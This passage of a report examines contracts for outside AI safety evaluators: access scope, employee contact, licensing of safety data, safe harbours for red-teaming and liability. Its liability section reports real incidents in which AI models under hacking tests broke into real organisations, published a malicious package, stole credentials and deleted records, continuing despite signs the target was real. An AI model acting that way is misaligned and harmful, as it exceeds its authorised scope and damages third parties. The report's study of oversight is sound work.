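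Scope clauses tend to grant access to "selected" models, tests or transcripts. The developer makes the selection, and an evaluator can't judge it without knowing what else exists. A simple remedy would be for the developer to provide an index of everything relevant, even if most of it stayed closed. The evaluator could then ask for a particular item and report a refusal. Transluce has a right to make such requests and report OpenAI's answers, though it has not said that it will get an index.

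### Staff approval, conflicts and cooling-off periods

Approving individual evaluators protects OpenAI against people who might leak or who have ties to a rival, but it could also let the company exclude a well-informed critic. An evaluator would be better protected if the developer had to explain any rejection in writing and the evaluator could disclose the number of rejections.

Cooling-off clauses restrict what a person can do for a period before or after a job. OpenAI's November protocols group them with disclosures of conflicts of interest. The clauses can stop an evaluator from carrying secrets straight to a competitor, or from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there. A ban on joining competitors doesn't address the second problem, so an agreement needs to specify which employers the clause covers. Most contract terms that stop people from taking a job are unenforceable in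 California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so a clause there might have to restrict which evaluation projects a person joins rather than where they work next.

Conflicts of interest can involve the whole organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but it is awkward for an assessor to have a possible buyer as a client.

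Payment terms vary too. Under its 2025 approach, OpenAI offered all its outside assessors payment that did not depend on their results, and some declined. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, but the companies provide it with a significant amount of free model usage.

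Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve when evaluators are embedded in the company. Anthropic supplies METR's team with hardware and desks, and could presumably take them back.

### What employees say

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, which documents are out of date, and which safeguards people routinely ignore. Developers worry that staff will disclose too much, or that an offhand, possibly mistaken remark will end up in a public report. Apollo Research's agreement addresses these concerns in several steps.

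Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reports that if anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Apollo can't publish information based on these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

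Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs and, if it found it, report it subject to redactions. If the logs were outside Apollo's scope, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the gap, correct the engineer's account, or refuse. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined an attestation relevant to its monitoring, but couldn't present the engineer's remark as a finding.

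This works reasonably well for facts that OpenAI doesn't mind confirming, and an attested statement is better evidence than a casual remark. It works less well for bad news. An employee who wants to warn Apollo may first have to tell OpenAI about the conversation, and many would probably not bother. The rule could also discourage approved employees, who can expect OpenAI to hear about a sensitive remark as soon as Apollo asks for an attestation.

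### The right to describe the agreement

The 2025 definition made the agreement's own terms confidential. An evaluator could have published a reassuring report but been barred from disclosing that the developer had chosen the documents or refused half its requests. Readers could not have told a thorough assessment from a superficial one.

The 2026 agreements are much better on this point. Apollo Research has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and describes as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce's right to report on its access requests has a similar purpose. At Anthropic, METR can disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material.

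These rights don't replace the missing evidence, since a reader who learns that OpenAI withheld something important still doesn't know what it was. But they give the developer more reason not to refuse, and a developer with nothing embarrassing to refuse loses very little by granting them. They also let an evaluator accept an imperfect agreement without misleading anyone, which may speed up negotiations.

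Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on minimum operating conditions for evaluators. A shared standard should make assessments easier to compare, because evaluators who each choose what to disclose may leave out different things. Transluce has promised to document its conditions against AEF-1, which is different from a promise by OpenAI to meet the standard. The report may therefore show that the pilot fell short on some points.

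### The dispute over employee-like access

The main complaint about OpenAI's pilots is that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx compared their position to that of an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

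These restrictions matter because many of the risks that embedded evaluators look for depend on a company's procedures and norms as much as on the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place a model is running and how staff respond to alarms. Documents may describe the official procedure, but the people doing the work know whether anyone follows it. Partly for this reason, Apollo Research argued in September for access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted a pilot with a limited scope, presumably because it thought this was better than nothing, and in December it said that OpenAI had narrowed the access further.

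Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. He says OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and he thinks the company may be retreating from that pledge, though he hopes the pilots will lead to wider access.

OpenAI argues that access should depend on what each assessment needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for judging important safety claims. The company told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and help establish good practice for the industry.

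That argument is fairly strong when the question is already clear. An evaluator checking whether a monitor catches a known type of misbehaviour needs the monitor, the model and some records, but not the staff's private messages. Slack also contains a lot about customers, colleagues and business plans. Having four organisations work at once means more people might leak something, whereas Anthropic began with six people from one evaluator.

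The case for restricting assessors' access is much weaker when nobody yet knows what the problem is. OpenAI's September principles, as Constantin quotes them, call for access that lets assessors "identify risks we may have missed". A company can't decide in advance which documents reveal a risk it has missed. Anthropic, a close competitor with similar secrets, found a way to offer more access by giving METR's team nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have.

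The critics are right that the pilots fall short of what Altman promised, but they could still be useful. METR is free to investigate a whole training run, which may reveal more than a casual search of Slack would. Wide access helps the public less when the developer redacts most of the evidence, so an evaluator choosing between two offers should consider both what it could see and what it could publish.

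### The dismissals at OpenAI

An access agreement binds the evaluator and the developer, but it doesn't necessarily specify what individual employees may say, and each employee has separate duties of confidentiality to the company. An evaluator may therefore be entitled to information that the employee they are speaking to has no clear authority to share.

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI described a breach of trust, cited an internal investigation, and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

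The three researchers dispute this, saying they don't believe they ever dealt with outside parties beyond what their jobs required. Koch (2026) gives more of their side in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. Balesni reported being told that OpenAI had lost trust because of too much contact with outside safety organisations. Wang's case seems to have been different, and involved an executive's email that Wang said was still accessible because of an IT error. Wang described opening it by accident and reporting it within minutes.

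Koch and the other two writers support AI whistleblowers and are strongly critical of OpenAI, so they are not neutral. But the company has published little evidence for its account, perhaps because employment disputes and confidential information limit what it can release. Outsiders can't tell who is right. According to the Associated Press, Korbak was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. If that is accurate, both sides accepted that an employee would talk to an evaluator but disagreed about how.

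If the researchers broke OpenAI's procedures, a short, clear written list of permitted topics and channels might have stopped them, or at least made the breach easy to demonstrate; if they were doing their jobs, the list would have protected them. The protocols OpenAI published in November for its embedded assessments cover discussions with employees, though nobody has shown that the dismissals prompted the protocols.

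The effect on other employees is harder to judge. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. No one has tested this with a survey or other data, but employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with evaluators have a clear incentive to get a lawyer's approval before answering a difficult question. Each request adds a delay that the access agreement doesn't mention, and in a six-week embedded assessment, waiting even a few days for each answer would use up much of the time.

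A developer could reduce the problem by giving named employees written authority to answer an evaluator's questions within the agreed scope, and by promising not to punish honest mistakes they report promptly. The evaluator should ask to see that authority before work starts. Whistleblower law may also protect some disclosures, but employees shouldn't need to rely on it to answer a routine question about a monitoring system.

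## Checking licences, data rights and ownership

Legal review also has to establish who holds the rights to everything the parties share. A developer adopting an outsider's safety method needs to know that the outsider has the legal right to share every part of it. When an evaluator asks to read logs or training data, the developer's lawyers check whether the developer is allowed to disclose that material. Outside researchers can answer most questions about their own material months before any developer asks, so this is one of the easier parts of the review to do early.

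### Software licences

A safety method usually comes as code, often with a dataset and sometimes with a trained model, and each part can have a different licence. Copyright protects code from the moment someone writes it, so the reviewer looks for permission to use it.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change and sell the code, provided they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also require anyone who distributes a program built on the code to release that program's source code on the same terms. A developer that runs a GPL tool only on its own servers usually doesn't trigger this requirement. The Affero version of the GPL extends the requirement to modified software that people use over a network, and some companies ban it for that reason.

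Code with no licence is worse for a developer than copyleft code, because the developer needs the owner's permission to build on it, even if anyone can read it on a public site such as GitHub. If the person who wrote the code also owns it, a single email asking for permission may be enough.

### Dataset licences and two audits

Many research datasets have licences that forbid commercial use. The widely used Creative Commons licences define non-commercial use as use not primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. A developer's lawyer could argue that a one-off safety experiment qualifies. The argument is much weaker for a monitor that runs inside a paid product, so a cautious lawyer will ask the owner for permission. Some licences have a "share-alike" term, which requires anyone who adapts the data to release the result under the same licence. It is unclear whether a model trained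 on the data counts as an adaptation.

Reviewers can't rely on the licence shown on a hosting site. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the licences of 1,858 datasets in 44 widely used collections. The datasets are for fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model more helpful and less harmful, so they are close to what a safety team might offer. For each dataset, they looked for a licence its creators had given the data itself, then compared it with the entries on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

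The three sites listed no licence for 69–72% of the datasets. The team's own search cut that to about 31%. For 16–29% of the datasets, depending on the site, the entry looked more permissive than the real licence. This count includes restricted datasets that a site listed with no licence. The team thinks contributors often mistook a licence on the accompanying code for a licence on the data. By the team's reading, 46% of the datasets allowed commercial use and 23% allowed only non-commercial or academic use.

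*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit of 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models with permissive licence labels on Hugging Face. It checked whether each repository contained the licence text, and found no full text for 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study. Also, even when a dataset had complete notices, only about 28% of the models trained on it kept them.

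Jewitt and colleagues argue that missing licence text can put reuse outside the licence, leaving the work under ordinary copyright. That is a fair legal point, but the 96.5% figure probably overstates the practical danger. Someone who labels a dataset "MIT" evidently wants people to use it, and would have a weak case if they sued. A careful reviewer may still hold up a project over the missing file, which the creator could have added in a few minutes. The wrong labels in the 2023 audit are more serious, because the real owner may never have agreed to commercial use.

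### Data written by a competitor's model

Researchers often label data with a commercial model because it is much cheaper than paying people. About 12% of the datasets in the 2023 audit had annotations written with OpenAI's models.

The companies that sell these models restrict what customers may do with the output. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 makes the customer the owner of the output, but forbids using it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) spelled out one exception, which let customers use output to build models that mainly categorise, classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute those models or make them commercially available to third parties. Many safety monitors are classifiers, so a research team could build one under this exception and then break its condition by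 giving the monitor to a developer. A reviewer needs the terms that applied on the day the team generated the output.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use its service to build competing products or train competing models. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model* gives two reasons: models trained on Claude's output may lack its safety controls, and customers would be using Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors. Neither concern applies strongly to a monitor that a competitor uses only to catch its own models misbehaving. But a lawyer has to apply the wording of the terms, and could reasonably worry that a better monitor gives the competitor a better product to sell.

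These terms are contracts with the customer who generated the output. Mahari and colleagues note that people dispute whether the terms bind someone who only received the data, though the company selling the model might have other claims, such as unfair competition. A large developer probably has its own account with the competitor and so has accepted similar terms. It could lose that account, as one OpenAI team lost access to Claude in 2025. An older version of Anthropic's terms also barred customers from helping a third party do what the terms prohibited. The same version allowed competing models with Anthropic's express approval, so it may be worth asking for permission.

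### Employers and patents

A researcher can license only what they own. In the United States, an employer usually owns the code employees write as part of their jobs, while a contractor usually keeps the copyright unless a written agreement transfers it. Universities have their own policies, and many claim ownership of inventions and some software but leave academic papers to their authors. A doctoral student who puts an Apache licence on a repository may therefore be licensing the university's property.

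Ownership is harder to check in joint projects. The Data Provenance Initiative's paper lists eleven affiliations, including universities, companies and research labs. A lawyer clearing software from a team like that might need to check with several of those institutions, and a university's technology-transfer office has little reason to hurry over a tool that will never earn it money.

Patents are separate from copyright, so a patent on a monitoring method could cover a developer's own version even if its engineers never copied the original code. Under Apache 2.0, each contributor also licenses any of its own patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents, so it is less clear whether it covers them. A patent search may miss a recent application, because patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after filing. The researchers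 can ask their employer whether it has filed one and put the answer in writing.

### What the copyright cases mean for outside data

A lawsuit that book authors brought against Anthropic, over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, helps explain why lawyers ask where data came from. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports an earlier ruling by Judge William Alsup that companies may train on books they bought legally, but not on illegal copies. The same novel could therefore be safe or unsafe to use, depending on how someone obtained it. The reviewer can't tell this from the text, so they need a record of where the copy came from.

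The two sides agreed terms in August 2025. In July 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a payment of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed. At that rate, a developer could owe $3 million for an outside dataset containing passages from 1,000 such books. A court could award far more or less, since the notice to authors gave a range of $200 to $150,000 per work.

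The settlement would not protect Anthropic if it accepted an outside dataset today that contained text from the same pirated books. The authors gave up claims over past copying and training, but kept any claims about past AI outputs and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

In a second case, Ross Intelligence hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 memos for training a legal search engine. The writers based many of the memos' questions on headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Westlaw, a legal research service, add to court opinions. A federal appeals court held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. Ross did not contest that the contractor's copying counted as its own, so the court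 didn't have to decide that point. A developer's lawyer would still be unwise to assume that only the outside team is liable for its copying.

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the Third Circuit's decision as the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The decision rested largely on competition, because Ross wanted customers to use its product instead of Westlaw. The court stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, but lawyers expected to test its reasoning in other AI lawsuits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the wider question of fair use in AI training was still open on 5 November.

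Safety work should have a better fair use case than Ross did, because a monitor that flags misbehaving agents does not substitute for the novels or news articles in its training data. The main exception is data that someone created to train monitors. Mahari and colleagues argued in 2023 that fair use is less likely to cover datasets made solely for machine learning, because the developer would be using them for the purpose their creators intended. The Ross decision strengthens that argument because it emphasised similarity of purpose. A developer should rely on a licence for such a dataset.

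Nobody appears to have published evidence that either case delayed a safety project. But both cases give a reviewer good reason to ask for records of where the data came from, and a team without those records will need time to reconstruct them.

### Showing logs and training data to an evaluator

A developer that wants to show logs to an evaluator must first check what it promised its customers. Under OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, the company may use business customers' content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It may not use the content to develop or improve its services unless the customer agrees. An evaluator looking for criminals who misuse the model is plausibly helping to prevent abuse. A study of whether the model deceives its overseers is harder to justify under the permitted uses, especially if OpenAI then uses the findings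 to train a better model.

The agreement also lets OpenAI share confidential information only with affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need it and have accepted equally strict confidentiality terms. An evaluator might qualify as a contractor, but some evaluators would dislike being called one because they want to be seen as independent. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* address part of the problem in advance by having customers agree that, for models Anthropic designates as "Covered Models", it may retain their inputs and outputs and review them for safety. Anthropic's lawyers would still have to decide whether an outside evaluator may do this review on its behalf.

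Personal data needs a separate check, because a transcript can identify someone even without account details. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*, when users submit a conversation as feedback, Anthropic separates it from their user and customer IDs before using it. The conversation omits raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but can include anything the user copied into the chat. If a user pasted in a colleague's medical letter, the transcript could still contain the colleague's name and diagnosis. European data protection law generally still applies if the company can link the text to a person.

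Software can find names, addresses and passwords and replace them with consistent placeholders, so that the evaluator can still follow who said what, but it will miss some. If 1,000 of 50,000 transcripts contain a customer's secret and the software catches 99% of them, ten will reach the evaluator. Heavy redaction also rules out some tests, such as those of how a model handles personal data. For those tests the evaluator could use invented customer data, or run its analysis on the developer's machines and receive only totals and a few examples that privacy staff have approved.

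Large business customers may have negotiated stricter terms than the standard ones. The quickest solution is to leave their logs out, but the developer should tell the evaluator that it has done so, because those customers may use the model in ways nobody else does.

Licensed training data can cause the same difficulty. A publisher might let a developer train on its archive without letting anyone outside the developer read it. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI covers relevant training data, so this problem can arise in a real assessment. The developer can ask the publisher for permission to share the archive, or give the evaluator a description of its contents and size instead. A description may be enough for an evaluator who is studying how the developer rewarded a model during training, but not for one who suspects that the archive taught the model something dangerous.

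### Who owns an evaluator's results

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 let evaluators use their own work for some purposes but do not settle who owns it. The evaluator "retains, or OpenAI licenses back to Supplier, as applicable", the right to use what it creates or discovers for research, academic publication, science and education. If a contract transfers ownership to OpenAI, the evaluator therefore still has these rights under a licence.

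In both cases, OpenAI's rules on secrecy and approval still apply, and the use must not be commercial. The ban on commercial use matters most to evaluators that charge for their work. If one of them writes a new deception test while working for OpenAI and then runs it at Google DeepMind for a fee, the fee probably makes this a commercial use. Even running it for free could be a problem, because using the test on a competitor's systems might disclose confidential work product.

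Ownership can also affect whether a test stays useful. A developer that owns the test questions could train its next model on them, and the model would then score well whether or not it had become safer.

Developers such as OpenAI also need to be able to fix any flaw an evaluator finds, without asking permission or paying again. A broad licence to use the findings would allow this and let the evaluator keep its tests and report. The licence should bar the developer from training on the test questions. Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, but that doesn't determine who owns the tests behind the report.

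Evaluators can protect their existing tests by listing them in the contract and archiving dated copies before the job starts. The dated copies would also help show that OpenAI's secrecy terms don't cover those tests. An evaluator that improves an old test during the job should keep both versions, or it may have trouble showing which parts predate the job.

Under OpenAI's services agreement, researchers who study a public model through an ordinary business account own the output, but OpenAI may use any feedback they send it without restriction or payment.

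### A worked example: an outside monitoring tool

Suppose a university team offers a developer a tool that reads transcripts of AI agents at work and flags attempts to evade oversight. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence. The team trained the tool's classifier on 20,000 transcripts from another research group, which allows only non-commercial use of them. A competitor's model generated the labels for which transcripts contain an evasion attempt.

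| Part | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Clears | Keep the licence text and notices; confirm that the university agreed to the licence |
| Transcripts | Need permission | Ask the other group for a licence that covers the developer's use |
| Labels | Can be rebuilt | Relabel with the developer's own model or with people |
| Trained classifier | Can be rebuilt | Retrain once the transcripts and labels clear |

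The developer can't safely use the classifier until it has both new labels and the right to use the transcripts. The request to the other research group should go out first, because neither the developer nor the team controls how long the answer takes.

The developer could also avoid the request by running the team's code on transcripts from its own internal tests, which contain no customer data, and having its own model label them. Copyright protects the team's code and text but not the idea behind the tool, so this should be lawful as long as no patent covers the method. It may also produce a better monitor, since the transcripts would come from the agents the developer wants to watch.

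However, the team's published accuracy figures would no longer apply. A monitor that caught 95% of evasion attempts in the original data might catch far fewer after retraining on new transcripts and labels, so the developer would have to test it again. The team can reduce this uncertainty before approaching anyone by training a second version on unrestricted data and reporting how much accuracy it loses. If the loss is small, the developer can start with the second version while waiting for permission to use the first.

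### A release checklist for outside researchers

A team that expects a developer to use its work can prepare the following before release:

- **Parts list.** List the code, the outside software it depends on, the data, the labels and any trained model, with the version and source of each.
- **Licence files.** Put the full licence text and copyright notice in every repository, and license the code and data separately.
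- **Origin of the data.** Record who collected it, when, from where and on what terms. Keep receipts or permissions for anything bought or borrowed.
- **Model-written material.** Name each model that wrote text or labels, give the dates, and save a copy of the terms that applied then.
- **Ownership.** Get written confirmation from each author's university or employer that the team may license the work, and check the conditions of any grant.
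- **Patents.** State whether any author or employer has filed an application that covers the method.
- **Personal data.** Explain what the data says about real people, what they agreed to, and how the team removed identifying details.
- **Unrestricted version.** Publish a version without the non-commercial data and competitor-written labels, together with its test results.
- **Someone who can sign.** Name a person with authority to grant a further licence, and a second person in case the first is away.

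## Liability, safe harbours and compelled disclosure

Once the two sides have agreed on access, publication and ownership, their lawyers still have to consider three legal risks. An outside tester may worry that the developer will sue over the testing. Both sides may worry about who pays if a test harms another company. They may also hesitate to put their findings in writing, because a court could later order them to hand over the report. A clause that addresses one of these risks usually does little to reduce the other two.

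### When testing could break the law

Researchers who test public models under the standard terms of service have the least protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws, including jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). A company can enforce its terms by closing the researcher's account or suing for breach of contract.

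The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access allowed. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. A developer could argue that it never authorised anyone to trick its model. The Supreme Court made this argument harder in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they have. But it left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits. Jailbreaking a model through an ordinary account therefore probably doesn't violate the CFAA, while using the model to reach another customer's files could well do so.

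Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers worried that a model's safeguards might count as such a lock, and asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption. In October 2024 the Office recommended against one. It found that the problems researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them. It also doubted that ordinary prompting techniques bypass a lock at all, which should reassure researchers a little. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

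Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They also note that when OpenAI sought to have parts of the *New York Times*' copyright suit dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The paper describes no lawsuit against an AI safety researcher. Its evidence that fear changes what people study comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that this leaves out anyone who was put off the work entirely. Suspension is better documented than legal action, and it can be serious for a laboratory whose other projects depend on the same account.

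Criminal charges have been less likely since 2022, when the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as looking for security flaws, so it may not cover testing whether a model deceives its users. HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive and reward reports of flaws, asked the department for guidance on AI. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer says the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

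### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises. In a legal safe harbour, the company agrees not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules. It treats the research as authorised under the CFAA, makes no claim under the law against bypassing copyright locks, and waives any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sues the researcher, the company says publicly that the research was in good faith. A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offers an appeal, and restores accounts it suspended by mistake.

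In return, researchers test only the systems the rules cover, avoid harming users, stop if they come across private data, and report flaws promptly. They also keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. To help companies tell researchers from criminals, the paper suggests letting universities or nonprofits approve people in advance. Each institution would be responsible for any misuse of its access keys. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

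The proposal came with a review of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcing their usage policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have an appeals process. The existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so they could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed them. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper.

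In January 2026, HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made commitment that companies can adopt, adding to one for conventional security research that it had introduced in 2022 (HackerOne, 2026). Under the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts it exempts the research from conflicting terms of service and promises not to take legal action. HackerOne's guidance adds that the company may not decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection afterwards. Both rules improve on the terms that Longpre and colleagues criticised. However, new programmes get the conventional safe harbour automatically but have to opt in to the AI one, and opting in does not change which systems researchers may test.

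The leading developers have moved less far. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, which rewards people who report ways to abuse its products. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular dangers such as biology, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. Testers accepted for OpenAI's biology programme must sign an NDA. Anthropic's bug bounty also excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them by email. The company keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide whether researchers acted in good faith, though it generally presumes they did if they followed the rules. Anthropic (2026) had adopted HackerOne's conventional safe harbour for an older disclosure programme, but the field for HackerOne's AI safe harbour was blank in May. That programme had stopped accepting reports by then, so the blank field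 is weak evidence of Anthropic's present position.

An evaluator with an access agreement can get better protection, because the contract can authorise the testing. The authorising clause should cover everything in the work order, override the terms of service, and protect testers who accidentally exceed the agreed scope if they stop and report it quickly. It should also name someone who can restore a suspended account at a weekend, since automated abuse detection may well flag a safety test. Charnock and colleagues expect the hard part to be defining the clause's limits precisely enough to protect honest work without excusing anything else.

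Even a perfectly drafted safe-harbour clause waives only the developer's own claims. Prosecutors and foreign governments can still bring charges. If a test reaches a third company's computers, that company is not bound by the clause because it never agreed to it.

### The July 2026 incidents

This happened several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations' systems during hacking tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The security company Irregular built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access.

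Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database of customer or business records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library that most Python programmers install code from. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

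Anthropic's September follow-up added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records and downloaded user data in bulk, so the possible damages are larger than the July account suggested.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) places the misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment". That is where the connection was, but the July disclosure explains more fully who was at fault. It attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, reports that neither knew about it, and lists checks that both could have made. Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. This describes how its engineers would work and is probably not an admission of legal liability.

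According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, internet access was unintentionally available, and the clash of names was due to human error. Several of Irregular's customers had the same problem with this test. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with customers, but its account doesn't make clear whose job it was to close the connection.

| Cause | Who controlled it |
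|---|---|
| Open internet connection | Irregular's environment, after a misunderstanding with Anthropic |
| Fictional name that matched a real web address | Irregular |
| Prompt that denied internet access and set no limits on where to search | Anthropic, by its own account |
| Model running without its usual cyber safeguards | Anthropic, as is standard for these tests |
| No adequate real-time monitoring | Both |
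| Model that carried on despite evidence that the target was real | Anthropic |

The last row became more important in September. Anthropic had first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but after further study it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An evaluator sued over a future incident could cite these figures to argue that the developer knew what its model might do. The developer could reply that this is why it insisted on a sealed environment.

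No court has decided who is liable when a model breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack. One part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) says a prosecutor or victim could call it reckless to run a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some route to outside computers. It compares this with *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-copying program spread across computer networks without further direction. An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases involving AI.

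The argument fits OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face better than Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI knew that its test environment had one link to the outside, through third-party software, whereas Anthropic and Irregular apparently believed that theirs was sealed. Even in OpenAI's case, someone would have to show that a person intended the unauthorised access. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do this kind of harm.

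An ordinary negligence claim is easier to imagine, since the victim would only have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss the law recognises. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a wider dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause, even if the companies were careful. So far the victims have been forgiving. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue, and that a Meta model also hacked another company during testing. An evaluator's lawyer can't assume that the next victim will be another AI company that is equally forgiving.

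### Indemnities, caps and insurance

The contract between a developer and an evaluator determines which of them ends up paying if an injured company sues, but it can't stop that company from suing either of them. An indemnity makes one party cover the other's losses from specified claims, and a liability cap limits what one party can owe the other. Large companies' purchasing forms often include a broad indemnity from the supplier, which may be reasonable for a cloud provider but could force a nonprofit to close.

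A single contract clause can greatly change how much an evaluator owes when a test causes harm. As an invented example, suppose a nonprofit evaluator with $1.5 million in reserves takes on a $200,000 job. A test goes wrong and harms an outside company, and damages, investigation and legal fees come to $5 million. The evaluator was 30% at fault, and its insurance pays up to $2 million after the first $50,000.

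| Contract term | Insurer pays | Evaluator pays | Developer pays |
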